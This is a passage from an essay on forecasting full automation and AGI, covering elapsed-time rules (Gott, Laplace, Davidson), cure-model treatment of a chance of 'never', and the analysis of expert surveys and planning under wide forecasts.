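For example, if λg is 5% a year, people keep 37% of their present tasks after 20 years and 0.7% after a century. The share never reaches zero, but only if tasks are infinitely divisible. If people now do 20,000 distinct tasks, the number left falls below one after about 200 years. An endless tail of harder tasks is therefore a better argument for a very long delay than for "never".

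A limit seems more plausible for the work people do now, because a brain has a fixed size and a lifetime is short. But three centuries of machinery can't settle the matter, because we would see the share of manual work keep falling without reaching zero whether the tail is endless or machines have not yet reached a limit.

How much work machines have automated also depends on which tasks we count. Weber (2021) argues in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* that machines took over most tasks long ago and that we hardly notice. About half of American workers farmed in the late 1800s, and fewer than 2% do today. Powered machinery has come fairly close to fully automating the jobs of 1712, such as threshing, spinning and hauling. Much of today's manual work is in jobs that hardly existed then, such as wiring houses.

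### Speed, and the comparison with language

AI is also improving much faster than steam engines did. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. On DeLong's figures, steam engines took 150 years to become forty times as efficient. At 13-fold a year, the cost of a given AI benchmark score falls forty-fold in about 17 months.

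The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older, by about 4.7-fold a year after two years. This price covers answering test questions, but not the time people spend checking and correcting AI's work. Making Newcomen's engine forty times cheaper would not have enabled it to pick fruit, and lower AI prices likewise help only with tasks that AI can already do.

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, argue that AI is better compared to language, writing and the printing press than to steam, because it works with words and symbols, which nearly every job uses. It also spreads over an existing network. Steam power took decades to spread through the economy, while ChatGPT had over 100 million users two months after its release. This is a good reason to expect faster adoption, at least for work at a computer, though the number of users doesn't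 show how much of their work AI does.

But the comparison with language doesn't support the case for full automation. Writing and printing let people do more mental work, and a book is useless without a reader. Fang and colleagues themselves expect AI to complement human thinking. In their main equation, AI multiplies human capacity and effort, so output would be zero if people contributed nothing, however large the multiplier. The equation therefore can't represent machines doing all the work.

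### Forecasting from elapsed time alone

It is possible to make a forecast from nothing but the time people have already waited. Let the whole wait for full automation last L years, of which t have passed, and assume that today is equally likely to fall at any point in it. The fraction of the wait behind us is t/L. The wait has at least T years left if L is at least t + T, which means that this fraction is no more than t/(t + T). Since every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely,

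P(at least T more years) = t / (t + T).

The probability is one half when T equals t, so the median further wait is as long as the wait so far. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized this reasoning in 1993. He had first tried it in 1969 on the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. The formula gives the wall a 29% chance of lasting at least 20 more years, and it did last that long.

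Applied to full automation, it gives:

| Start of the wait | Years so far | Chance by 2041 | Chance by 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1712, Newcomen's engine | 314 | 5% | 19% | 2340 |
| 1956, the workshop that launched AI research | 70 | 18% | 51% | 2096 |
| 2000, roughly when computing power to match a brain became affordable | 26 | 37% | 74% | 2052 |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 79% | 95% | 2030 |

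The answer depends entirely on the starting date, which is the formula's only input. Moving that date from 1712 to 2022 shifts the median by 310 years without any new information about AI.

A year of failure is informative only if people could have succeeded in that year. Nobody could have automated all work before computers existed, so the years from 1712 to 1956 are weak evidence of how hard it is for AI researchers. Someone can still defend starting the count in 1712 by arguing that engines and AI belong to one long effort to replace human labor. Starting in 2022 is a problem because people would choose that date for the progress that had just become obvious, so today is not a random point in the wait for full automation.

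The formula gives "never" a probability of zero, because t/(t + T) approaches zero as T grows, though it does so slowly. Counting from 1712, the chance of waiting more than another thousand years is 24%, compared with 7% counting from 1956.

### Laplace's rule and Davidson's correction

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives nearly the same numbers. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the outset that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). The chance of m more failures in a row is

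(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied this to AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Researchers had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020, so the chance of 16 more years of failure was 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of success by 2036. Counting from 1800 instead gives 7%, and counting from 2000 gives 43%.

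Davidson, who wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does not believe the 20%. The same rule would have given the founders of AI a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. He therefore replaces the 50% with a much smaller chance, 1/N. With his preferred settings, the chance of m more failures after n becomes

(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1).

This is Gott's formula with N − 1 years added to the wait. Davidson's central value for N is 300, so in 2020 it was as if researchers had already been trying for 363 years. That happens to be close to the time since Newcomen, so this version's 4% chance by 2036 is close to the 5% that counting from 1712 would have given in 2020 for the same period.

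The starting date now matters much less. With N at 100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance by 2036 only from 9% to 12%. The value of N matters more, and Davidson has only weak evidence for it. He compares AI with other ambitious research efforts, including eleven successes that took a median of 75 years, and settles on a range from 100 to 1,000. As N rises across that range, the chance by 2036 falls from 9% to 1.5%.

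He also measures the wait in effort instead of years. If each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as a trial, the central estimate for 2036 rises to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system counts, it rises to 15%, because computing power has been growing fast.

Davidson's final forecast gives each of the three methods a weight of 30% and puts the other 10% on AGI being impossible. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He is one of the few forecasters who give a separate probability for "never", although he chose it by intuition.

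### Evidence that should override the clock

Davidson offers his numbers as a starting point. They are meant to be reasonable for someone who has lived in isolation since 1956 and has heard each year only how much effort went into AI and that AGI had not arrived. They therefore leave out what AI can do and how fast it is improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. For cognitive work, it now probably makes them too low, because AI has since proved major theorems and writes most of the code at leading AI companies. AI has made less difference to physical work.

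Gott's formula puts the odds of arrival within T years at T to t, or 15 to 70 for arrival by 2041 if we count from 1956. A forecaster might judge that recent progress was five times as likely if full automation is coming by 2041 as if it is not. She would then multiply the odds by five, to 75 to 70, which raises the chance from 18% to 52%. If she counts from 1712, the same evidence raises it only from 5% to 19%. The evidence would have to be much stronger to make the choice of starting date unimportant.

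Evidence about the machines themselves can deserve that much weight, as the replacement of farm horses shows. In 1920, 208 years after Newcomen's engine, a forecaster counting from that engine would have used the formula to get a 16% chance that engines would replace horses on American farms within forty years. By 1960, nearly nine-tenths of the horses and mules were gone. Events with a 16% chance happen fairly often, so this doesn't refute the formula, but the forecaster could have done much better by looking at the Fordson tractor, which was light, cheap and already on sale, and could do many of the jobs that had kept farmers dependent on horses.

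Better pumps in 1750 would have been poor evidence that tractors were near. Similarly, higher mathematics scores should now change a forecast of full automation less than progress on work that AI does badly. A robot that could rewire unfamiliar houses for less than an electrician charges would justify a much earlier date, and so would an AI agent that could learn a new job in a few weeks. Another ten years of improving test scores, with robots still unable to do such wiring work, would be a good reason to move the date later.

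## How to write down a forecast that includes never

A forecast that allows for "never" needs two judgments: how likely full automation is to happen at all, and when it would come if it does. Let p be the chance that it ever happens, and let G(t) be the chance that it has happened by year t, assuming that it happens at some point. The overall chance that it has happened by year t is then

F(t) = p × G(t).

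If p is the chance that full automation ever happens, and G is the chance that it comes by a given year if it ever does, then the overall chance that it comes by that year is F = p × G. Over time, G climbs towards 100%, so F climbs towards p and levels off there. The chance of never is 1 − p. For example, someone who gives a 90% chance that full automation ever happens, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2060 if it does, gives a 45% chance that it comes by 2060. Her curve levels off at 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of never.

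Medical statisticians use the same formula in cure models, which divide patients into those who will relapse, on dates that follow G, and those who never will. Traditional methods for analysing relapses assume that every patient would eventually relapse. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces cure models to the 1940s and lists later uses in credit scoring and engineering. The model sets a cured patient's relapse date to infinity, and a forecaster can do the same for "never".

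Researchers can estimate p in a trial by following hundreds of patients and counting those who stay well. But AI has only one history, so forecasters have to use their judgment to choose p for full automation. The formula only keeps that judgment separate from the one about dates.

### What goes wrong without p

A forecast that gives any chance to never has no mean date. If a forecaster gives a 99% chance to 2040 and 1% to never, her mean wait is infinite, because 1% of infinity is still infinity. Her median is still 2040. In general, the median exists if p, the chance that the event ever happens, is above 50%. The year by which the event has a 90% chance of having happened exists only if p is above 90%.

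A curve that has to reach 100% cannot include a chance of never. Suppose a respondent gives 23% by 2040, 46% by 2060 and 71% by 2100, and also thinks there is a 10% chance of never, which nobody asks her about. An analyst who assumes that full automation must come eventually can fit a curve with a constant 1.8% chance each year. It passes within three percentage points of all three answers, so it looks like a good fit. But it gives less than a 1% chance that full automation will still not have happened by 2300, while she thinks the chance is more than 10%. The gamma curves that AI Impacts fits to its survey answers have the same problem.

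Respondents who can't say "never" may type an enormous number instead. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, which a handful of people could have produced. About 390 respondents answered in that format, and AI Impacts replaces "never" with 100 million years, so three such answers alone would raise the mean to about 770,000 years. Even for a 10% chance, the mean was about 508,000 years, according to Adamczewski's tables.

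### LEAP's answers as one curve

LEAP already asks in two steps: whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when, if so. Multiplying the median expert's 80% for the first answer by the chances in the second gives the overall forecast:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
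| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is near 2057. In its heading for these results, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote of "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and left out the condition. A reader who takes this literally will think the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050, when their answers imply 40%.

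Even 40% is only approximate, because the institute took the median of each answer separately. Suppose three panelists give these answers:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medians of the two answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 30%. The institute could avoid this mismatch by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

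The remaining 20% also combines "after 2100" with "never", so a reader has to divide it herself. If she assigns all of it to "never", p is 80% and the median date, if AGI ever comes, is 2050. If she assigns all of it to "after 2100", p is 100% and the median is 2057. If she assigns 8% to "never" and 12% to "after 2100", p is 92% and the median is about 2054.

### Revising the forecast as the years pass

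If full automation has not happened by year t, the dates before t drop out and everything that remains becomes more likely, including never:

P(never, given no arrival by t) = (1 − p) / (1 − F(t)).

LEAP's figures give a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100. If AGI has not arrived by 2039, that chance rises to 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. It rises to 33% if AGI has still not arrived by 2050, and to 50% if it has not arrived by 2065.

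The chance of arrival soon can rise at the same time. After a wait until year t, the chance of arrival within the next x years is

(F(t + x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

*Advanced models for predicting event occurrence in event-driven clinical trials* (2021) uses a version of this formula to predict how many patients in an ongoing trial will relapse or die. As of 2026, LEAP's figures give a 20% chance that AGI arrives between 2050 and 2065. If it hasn't arrived by 2050, that chance rises to 33%, even though the chance that it arrives before 2100 falls from 80% to 67%.

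People find this combination confusing. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, illustrate it with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. If L is the starting chance that it is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already found empty, the chances are

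in the desk: L(n − i) / (n − iL),

in the next drawer: L / (n − iL).

| Empty drawers | In the desk | In the next drawer | Not in the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 67% |

LEAP's forecast follows the same arithmetic, with 2050 as the fourth drawer and 2065 as the sixth. Falk and colleagues also describe a geneticist who was examining anesthetized flies while waiting for his dean to phone. If he stopped to answer, the flies would wake and escape. As the hour passed, he rightly grew both more doubtful that the dean would call and more nervous about starting another bottle of flies.

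Another of their examples is Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Because he starts at 100%, no number of empty busts can make him doubt it. If he had started at 50%, five empty busts would have lowered his probability to one in seven. Similarly, a forecaster who gives "never" a probability of zero will still be certain of full automation after a thousand years without it.

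How fast the doubt should grow depends on the shape of G. In the LessWrong thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), commenters started with a 90% chance that AI is possible and tried several curves. The table gives the chance that remains if AI has not arrived by each year:

| Dates if AI is possible | 2050 | 2070 | 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance, mean wait 50 years from 2000 | 77% | 69% | 55% |
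| Five breakthroughs in a row, same mean wait | 80% | 61% | 22% |
| Equally likely in any year from 2000 to 2100 | 82% | 73% | 8% |
| Bell curve around 2050, standard deviation 17 years | 82% | 52% | 2% |
| Bell curve around 2050, standard deviation 10 years | 82% | 17% | 0.03% |

If AI had not arrived by 2050, all five forecasters would lose little confidence that it ever would. If it still had not arrived by 2070, the forecaster with the narrowest curve should have almost given up, while the one who expected a constant yearly chance should still think AI more likely than not. One commenter concluded that early failures should only slightly reduce people's belief in AI, unless they had been highly confident of an early date. That is fair to people with wide forecasts, but it also means that someone can spread a forecast so widely that almost no delay counts against it.

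These revisions use only the fact that AI can't yet do all economically important work. A forecaster in 2050 would also know which jobs machines still couldn't do and how fast that list was shrinking, and that evidence should usually count for more.

### Building p from separate reasons

A single guess at p is hard to defend or criticise. It is easier to give each reason for "never" its own probability, then combine the probabilities.

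Full automation might never happen because of a fixed fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether any work is beyond all machines, or because some other event happens first. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, argue that medical researchers often confuse these two kinds of reason. They reanalysed data on 1,406 leukemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants. Patients over 30 were more likely than younger ones to die of something else before they could relapse, which made them look slightly more likely to be cured of relapse in a cure model. Putter and Andersen would rather ask what happens to the patients who don't relapse, and estimate the chance of that directly.

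The same approach works for full automation. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that no machine can ever do some of the work, and a 2% chance that machines will always cost more than people for some of it. If neither is true, she expects a 2% chance of full automation each year. She also sees a 0.1% chance each year that a catastrophe or a permanent worldwide ban ends AI research for good. (All these numbers are only for illustration.)

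The last risk is a race between two events. At constant yearly rates, the chance that the research ends first is its share of the combined rate, 0.1 / (2 + 0.1), or 4.8%. Full automation happens only if none of the three obstacles applies, so

p = 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.952 = 0.896,

and the chance of never is about 10%. With t in years from now, her whole forecast is

F(t) = 0.896 × (1 − e^(−0.021t)).

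This gives 23% by 2040, 46% by 2060, 71% by 2100 and 87% by 2200. The early figures match those of the respondent whose doubt the curve-fitting hid. Her overall median is 2065, or 2059 if we assume it happens eventually. There is no date by which her forecast reaches 90%.

The calculation also shows that p and the dates depend on each other. If she lowers the yearly chance of full automation from 2% to 0.5%, there is more time for the research to end permanently before it succeeds. The chance of that rises from 4.8% to 17%, and her total chance of never rises from 10% to 22%. A forecaster who moves her dates much later without changing p has probably made a mistake.

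Which reasons belong in the list depends on how the milestone is defined. For HLMI, she should leave out catastrophe, and if she leaves out the whole yearly risk, her chance of "never" falls to about 6%.

Listing the reasons for "never" separately also makes later revisions more accurate. If all the forecaster knows in 2100 is that full automation has not happened, her chance of never should be 35%. But if she is alive to revise her forecast and AI research is continuing, she also knows that no catastrophe or ban has ended it, which lowers the figure to 25%.

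### Asking other people

Medicine offers a precedent for asking *whether* before *when*. *Assurance Methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect* (2023) deals with drugs that may take months to work, or may not work at all. The interviewer first asks an expert for the probability that the survival curves of treated and untreated patients ever separate. Assuming they do, the expert then gives the probability of a delay and a range for its length. Finally, the interviewer reads further points off the fitted curve and asks whether the expert agrees.

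A survey about full automation could ask:

1. What is the chance that it ever happens?
2. If it does happen, by what years is it 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened?
3. Overall, what is the chance that it happens by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2500?
4. If it never happens, what is the most likely reason?

The third question is a check on the answers to the other two. A respondent might give a 60% chance by 2100, 62% by 2500 and 95% that it ever happens. That puts 33% on dates after 2500, which few people would do on purpose. If an interviewer showed her that number, she would probably say she had not thought about the difference between "very late" and "never".

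The far dates are there because a survey that stops at 2100 can't separate late arrivals from never. Clinical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends too soon. Under one test that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe, a cure model is acceptable only if an estimated fewer than 5% of the patients still well at the end are uncured. The forecaster with the 10% chance of never still has 29% of her probability left in 2100, and about 65% of that is for late arrival. The late share falls to 18% by 2200 and to about 3% by 2300, when nearly all the remaining probability is for never.

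"Ever" also needs an end point. Everyone eventually dies, so in a study that counts deaths as well as relapses, "cured" can only mean that the remaining risk has become negligible. A survey could similarly define "never" as "not by the year 3000", as long as the question includes that definition.

### Combining answers when some people say never

Suppose five people name the year by which full automation is 50% likely, and answer 2035, 2045, 2060, 2150 and "never". The median is 2060, because "never" counts as later than any date, but the mean doesn't exist. If the last person had typed 5000 instead, the mean would be 2658, which isn't close to anyone's answer.

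Müller and Bostrom's sample had 170 people. If one person in a group that size changes their answer from 2050 to 5000, the mean moves 17 years later and the median may not move at all. Among the most cited authors, the median year for a 90% chance was 2070 and the mean was 2168. For the Greek association, the median was 2093 and the mean was 2292. Even these means understate the respondents' doubt, because they leave out everyone who ticked "never".

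The analyst can avoid the problem by averaging everyone's F(t) for a given year, since F(t) already includes p. The pooled curve then levels off at the average p. She should not average p and G separately, because that gives everyone's dates equal weight, even those of someone who thinks full automation will probably never happen. Suppose one person is sure that full automation will happen and gives an 80% chance that it happens by 2050. Another gives it a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, a 10% chance of happening by 2050. Their overall chances for 2050 are 80% and 2%, which average 41%. Averaging p and G separately gives 60% × 45%, or 27%.

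The median is a poor summary of the chance of never itself, because it can hide a minority who think never is likely. If nine people are certain that full automation will happen and the tenth gives it a 10% chance, the median chance of never is zero and the mean is 9%. A survey should publish the mean along with the shares of people who gave never more than, say, 10% and more than 50%. Müller and Bostrom's counts of people who ticked "never" are useful for the same reason.

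### Planning with a wide forecast

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues for forecasts that cover decades. He says informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, since that would mean giving almost no chance that the others have better judgment. He also points out that individual forecasts are wide. In a set of estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval spanned at least 50 years.

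His own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He doesn't divide the 10% beyond that interval between "after about 2126" and "never".

A wide forecast for full automation seems right, because people who answer the same question still differ by decades. But some of the disagreement between forecasts comes from different milestones, so it is weaker support for a wide forecast than it looks. For example, combining a forecast for remote work with one for every occupation makes a wide curve partly because the two forecasts answer different questions.

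To show what the width means in practice, Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert AI by US presidential term. The current term gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and everything later 24%. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

He warns against two ways officials may react to the experts' uncertainty. They may pick whichever date suits them, which he compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much. He recommends giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them.

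Ord thinks people who work on AI risk may already be neglecting slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect. Ord gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A project that would otherwise be several times more valuable than the alternatives is still clearly better after that reduction. His advice depends on his dates. Someone who gives a 50% chance of arrival within five years would halve the book's value, and can also argue that preparations for an early date usually remain useful if AI comes late, while preparations for a late date are less often useful if it comes early.

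You can still plan this way when a forecast includes a chance of never. The mean wait is infinite, but the mean wait counting only the years up to a chosen date is always finite, and equals the area above the curve up to that date. For example, suppose a 25-year-old starts work as an accountant in 2026 and would retire in 2065. If we draw straight lines between LEAP's figures, she can expect about 27 of those 39 years to pass before the panel agrees that AGI exists, and she has a 40% chance of retiring first. She might keep her job after AGI arrives, since the forecast doesn't cover adoption, but given these odds she should probably train as an accountant only if she would be willing to change careers.

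Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, as military planners do, without first agreeing on exact probabilities. They also recommend deciding in advance what evidence should change the plan, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They think AI companies are best placed to measure this, although competition may discourage any one company from sharing its figures. They also suggest asking for conditional forecasts, because an official who hears "20%" doesn't learn whether anything she does would change it. For a forecast that includes never, the most useful conditional question is how much a worldwide pause would lower p and how much it would only delay the dates.

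### Whether a small chance of never means anything

A sceptic could object that a number like 4% for "no machine can do it" is invented and that nobody can ever prove it wrong, because full automation could still come later.

It is true that no one will observe "never". But p affects the forecast for every earlier date, and people can check those. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) sets out how to score forecasts of when something will happen if the observer stops watching at a fixed date, and extends the theory to events that may never happen. As a simple example, take two forecasters who both use LEAP's conditional dates, one with p at 100% and the other at 80%. They give 75% and 60% for arrival by 2065. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

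| By 2065 | Penalty with p = 100% | Penalty with p = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| It has happened | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| It has not happened | 1.39 | 0.92 |

Two forecasters who both give 60% for 2065 get the same score for that date, even if one doubts that AGI will ever come and the other just expects it late. Very small differences in the chance of "never" can't be scored usefully either. Forecasters who put it at 1% and 2% would give 74.3% and 73.5% for 2065, and no realistic number of forecasts would show which was better. The sceptic is right that nobody should argue over whether the chance is 1% or 2%.

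Leaving out never also means inventing a number, because it amounts to choosing zero. Writing "about 1%", if that is what the forecaster believes, barely changes the forecast now and lets her raise the chance of never as dates pass. She wouldn't reach even odds on never until 99% of the dates she had thought possible had passed.

Uncertainty about p also has little effect on near-term forecasts, though it matters more over centuries. If the forecaster with the 2% yearly chance can't decide whether p is 85% or 97%, her figure for 2040 is between 22% and 25%, and her figure for 2500 is between 85% and 97%. A company making a ten-year plan can therefore ignore the question.

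Putter and Andersen describe a more worrying way to get p wrong. They simulated 5,000 patients whose risk rose and fell in waves, and ended the follow-up during a lull. Standard tests gave strong evidence of a cure, and the fitted model put the cured share at about 55%, when the true share was zero. With longer follow-up, the estimate fell to 25%. AI research had lulls in the 1970s and again around 1990, and a forecaster who took either as a sign that progress had stopped for good would have been wrong. A future decade of stagnation would be a reason to expect later dates, but only weak evidence for never unless someone could also identify the obstacle.

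### A forecast in three sentences

For the ESPAI results, Adamczewski suggests telling readers that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. This is much better than a single year, but it leaves out never. A complete statement also needs the definition, a far date, the chance of never with its main reasons, and the evidence that would change the forecast. With the illustrative numbers from above, rounded to the nearest 5% because the inputs are rough, it could read:

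> The chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them, is 25% by 2040, 45% by 2060, 70% by 2100 and 85% by 2200. The chance that this never happens is 10%. A little over half of that 10% is for the possibility that some work may be beyond machines or always cheaper for people to do, and the rest is for a catastrophe or a permanent ban that may come first. If research is still under way in 2060 without success, the chance of never should rise to 15%. A robot that could rewire unfamiliar houses for less than an electrician charges would make all the dates earlier.
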